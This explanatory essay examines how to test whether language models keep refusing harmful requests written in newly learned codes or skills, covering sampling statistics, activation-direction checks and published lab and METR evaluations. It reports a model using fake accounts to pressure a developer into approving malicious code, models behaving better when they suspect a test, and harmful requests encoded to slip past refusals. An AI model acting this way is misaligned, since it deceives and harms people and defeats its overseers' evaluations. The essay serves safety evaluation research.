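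The 3,000 answers from the 60 skills are not independent trials. Answers through one skill tend to succeed or fail together, because a code that hides harm in one request will often hide it in others. Treating the answers as independent would give an upper bound of 0.1%, about fifty times lower than the bound based on 60 skills. But even if 4% of all skills failed on every request, a sample of 60 would include none of them 9% of the time.

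A standard formula for grouped data shows how much information the extra requests add. With *k* skills and *m* requests per skill, the effective number of trials for estimating the average failure rate is

*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

where *r* is the correlation between answers through the same skill. For 60 skills and 50 requests each, that gives:

| Correlation | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|
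| 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 508 |
| 0.5 | 118 |
| 1 | 60 |

The extra requests still make a bad skill easier to detect. If 5% of requests through a skill produce harmful answers, a test of 50 requests will miss the problem about 8% of the time. If the share is 1%, the test will miss it about 61% of the time. A skill that passes all 50 requests may therefore still be unsafe, and the bound applies only to the share of skills that would fail a test of this size with these requests.

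The bound also applies only to the source from which the skills were drawn. Sixty random letter tables provide no statistical evidence about invented languages or new tools, however many tables are possible. Sampling several kinds of skill helps, but it creates the same grouping problem at a higher level. If a tester draws ten skills from each of six kinds, and skills of the same kind always pass or fail together, the sample contains only six independent results. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39% of kinds. Even that figure requires a list of kinds to sample from, and nobody has a list of every skill users might invent.

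### Checks inside the model

If the model's weights are available, a researcher can extract the directions for harm and refusal from plain English requests and check whether they also activate on requests made through the new skill. This check should include only requests the model can understand, since even a harmful request would produce no signal of harm if the model couldn't read it.

Aziz and colleagues tested 23 languages using a direction they had extracted from ten languages with plenty of training data. In most languages, harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones along this direction more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. But in languages with little data, harmful requests scored lower, so fewer reached the range in which the model usually refuses. Suppose harmful English requests score about 10, harmless ones about 2, and the model refuses above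 7. If the same requests in another language score 6 and 1, the direction still separates them perfectly, but a researcher who kept the English threshold would conclude that the signal was missing.

One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold. Adding the direction to the model's activations also restored many refusals, though these languages needed a larger amount. This is good evidence that the models had some usable information about harm. It doesn't show that this information was as clear as it was in English, and the models still didn't refuse some requests after the researchers added the direction.

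Ivanova found that harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily in several rare languages, including Yoruba, which both studies covered. Both findings can be true, because Ivanova measured how well the requests formed separate clusters, while Aziz and colleagues measured how well one direction ranked them. Requests can overlap in most directions and still differ reliably along one. The studies also used different sizes of Qwen2.5, so the models may differ.

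A signal may also be present in a different part of the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a model that handles several Indian languages. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in layer 9, but the change that accompanied refusal grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18. Activations generally grow in later layers, which may explain part of that increase. The harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, so a researcher who looked only for the refusal signal could miss the model's detection of harm. When the researchers added the harm signal once, in layer 10, its effect faded before the output.

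A missing signal is therefore most informative when the same measurement works in the control conditions. If, after the lessons, a direction detects harm in plain English and in a familiar code but not in the new code, the model's usual representation of harm probably isn't responding to harm in the new code. The model might still represent that harm in another direction, or recognise it only once it begins to write its answer. A missing refusal signal is even weaker evidence that the model overlooked the harm, because a model can recognise harm without preparing to refuse.

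Researchers may find a direction in a model's activations that signals harm even if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The direction may also track alarming subjects such as weapons or drugs, in which case harmless requests on the same subjects would score highly too. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers can remove it and see whether the model complies more often, then compare the result with removing a random direction.

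That comparison needs care if the model already complies with most requests. Ivanova measures the effect of removing a direction as a share of the increase that was still possible:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing a direction extracted from Bashkir lowered the model's compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir from 88% to 72%. Without the 88% baseline, the 72% could be mistaken for a successful removal of refusal. The effect was about −1.3, because compliance fell by 16 points when it could have risen by at most 12.

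### Current practice at the laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published results from a test that teaches a model an invented skill with harmless material, then compares how the model behaves when using that skill with how it behaves on plain input. They have published work on parts of the problem. OpenAI tested deliberative alignment on requests in familiar encodings, and Anthropic's researchers studied very long runs of harmful examples.

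OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's broader approach, which combines fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers search for bad behaviour. A test on newly learned skills could fit into the fixed question sets or the audits.

In July, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods had revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that improving a model's results on these tests also made the model safer in actual use, and concluded that tests should match the kinds and lengths of tasks a model will be given after release. Tests built from incidents are realistic, but developers can write them only after a failure. By inventing skills for a model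 to learn, developers can look for some failures before users run into them, although the invented skills may be less like real work.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that runs throughout a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on context. A model that kept to its values in English but not in a code it had just learned would be misaligned in the second way. The company argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe context-dependent misalignment is low, but it lists as a limitation that some forms may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside summary for security specialists, notes that the company's overall rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

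METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

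This reasoning has the same structure as the competence correction. Low harm from a model that can't do much damage is weak evidence about its values, and it becomes less reassuring as the model becomes more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues' review has its own limits. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

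A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to the article, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference.

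An invented code is an especially obvious sign of a test, since few users open a conversation with thousands of words in one. Making plain English requests after the same lessons is a partial control, because the lessons give the model the same reason for suspicion in both conditions. But a harmful request in the code may still make the model more suspicious, and its values would then appear to carry over better than they do. Testers could reduce this suspicion by using skills that people plausibly teach a model at work, such as a company's private abbreviations or the commands of new software.
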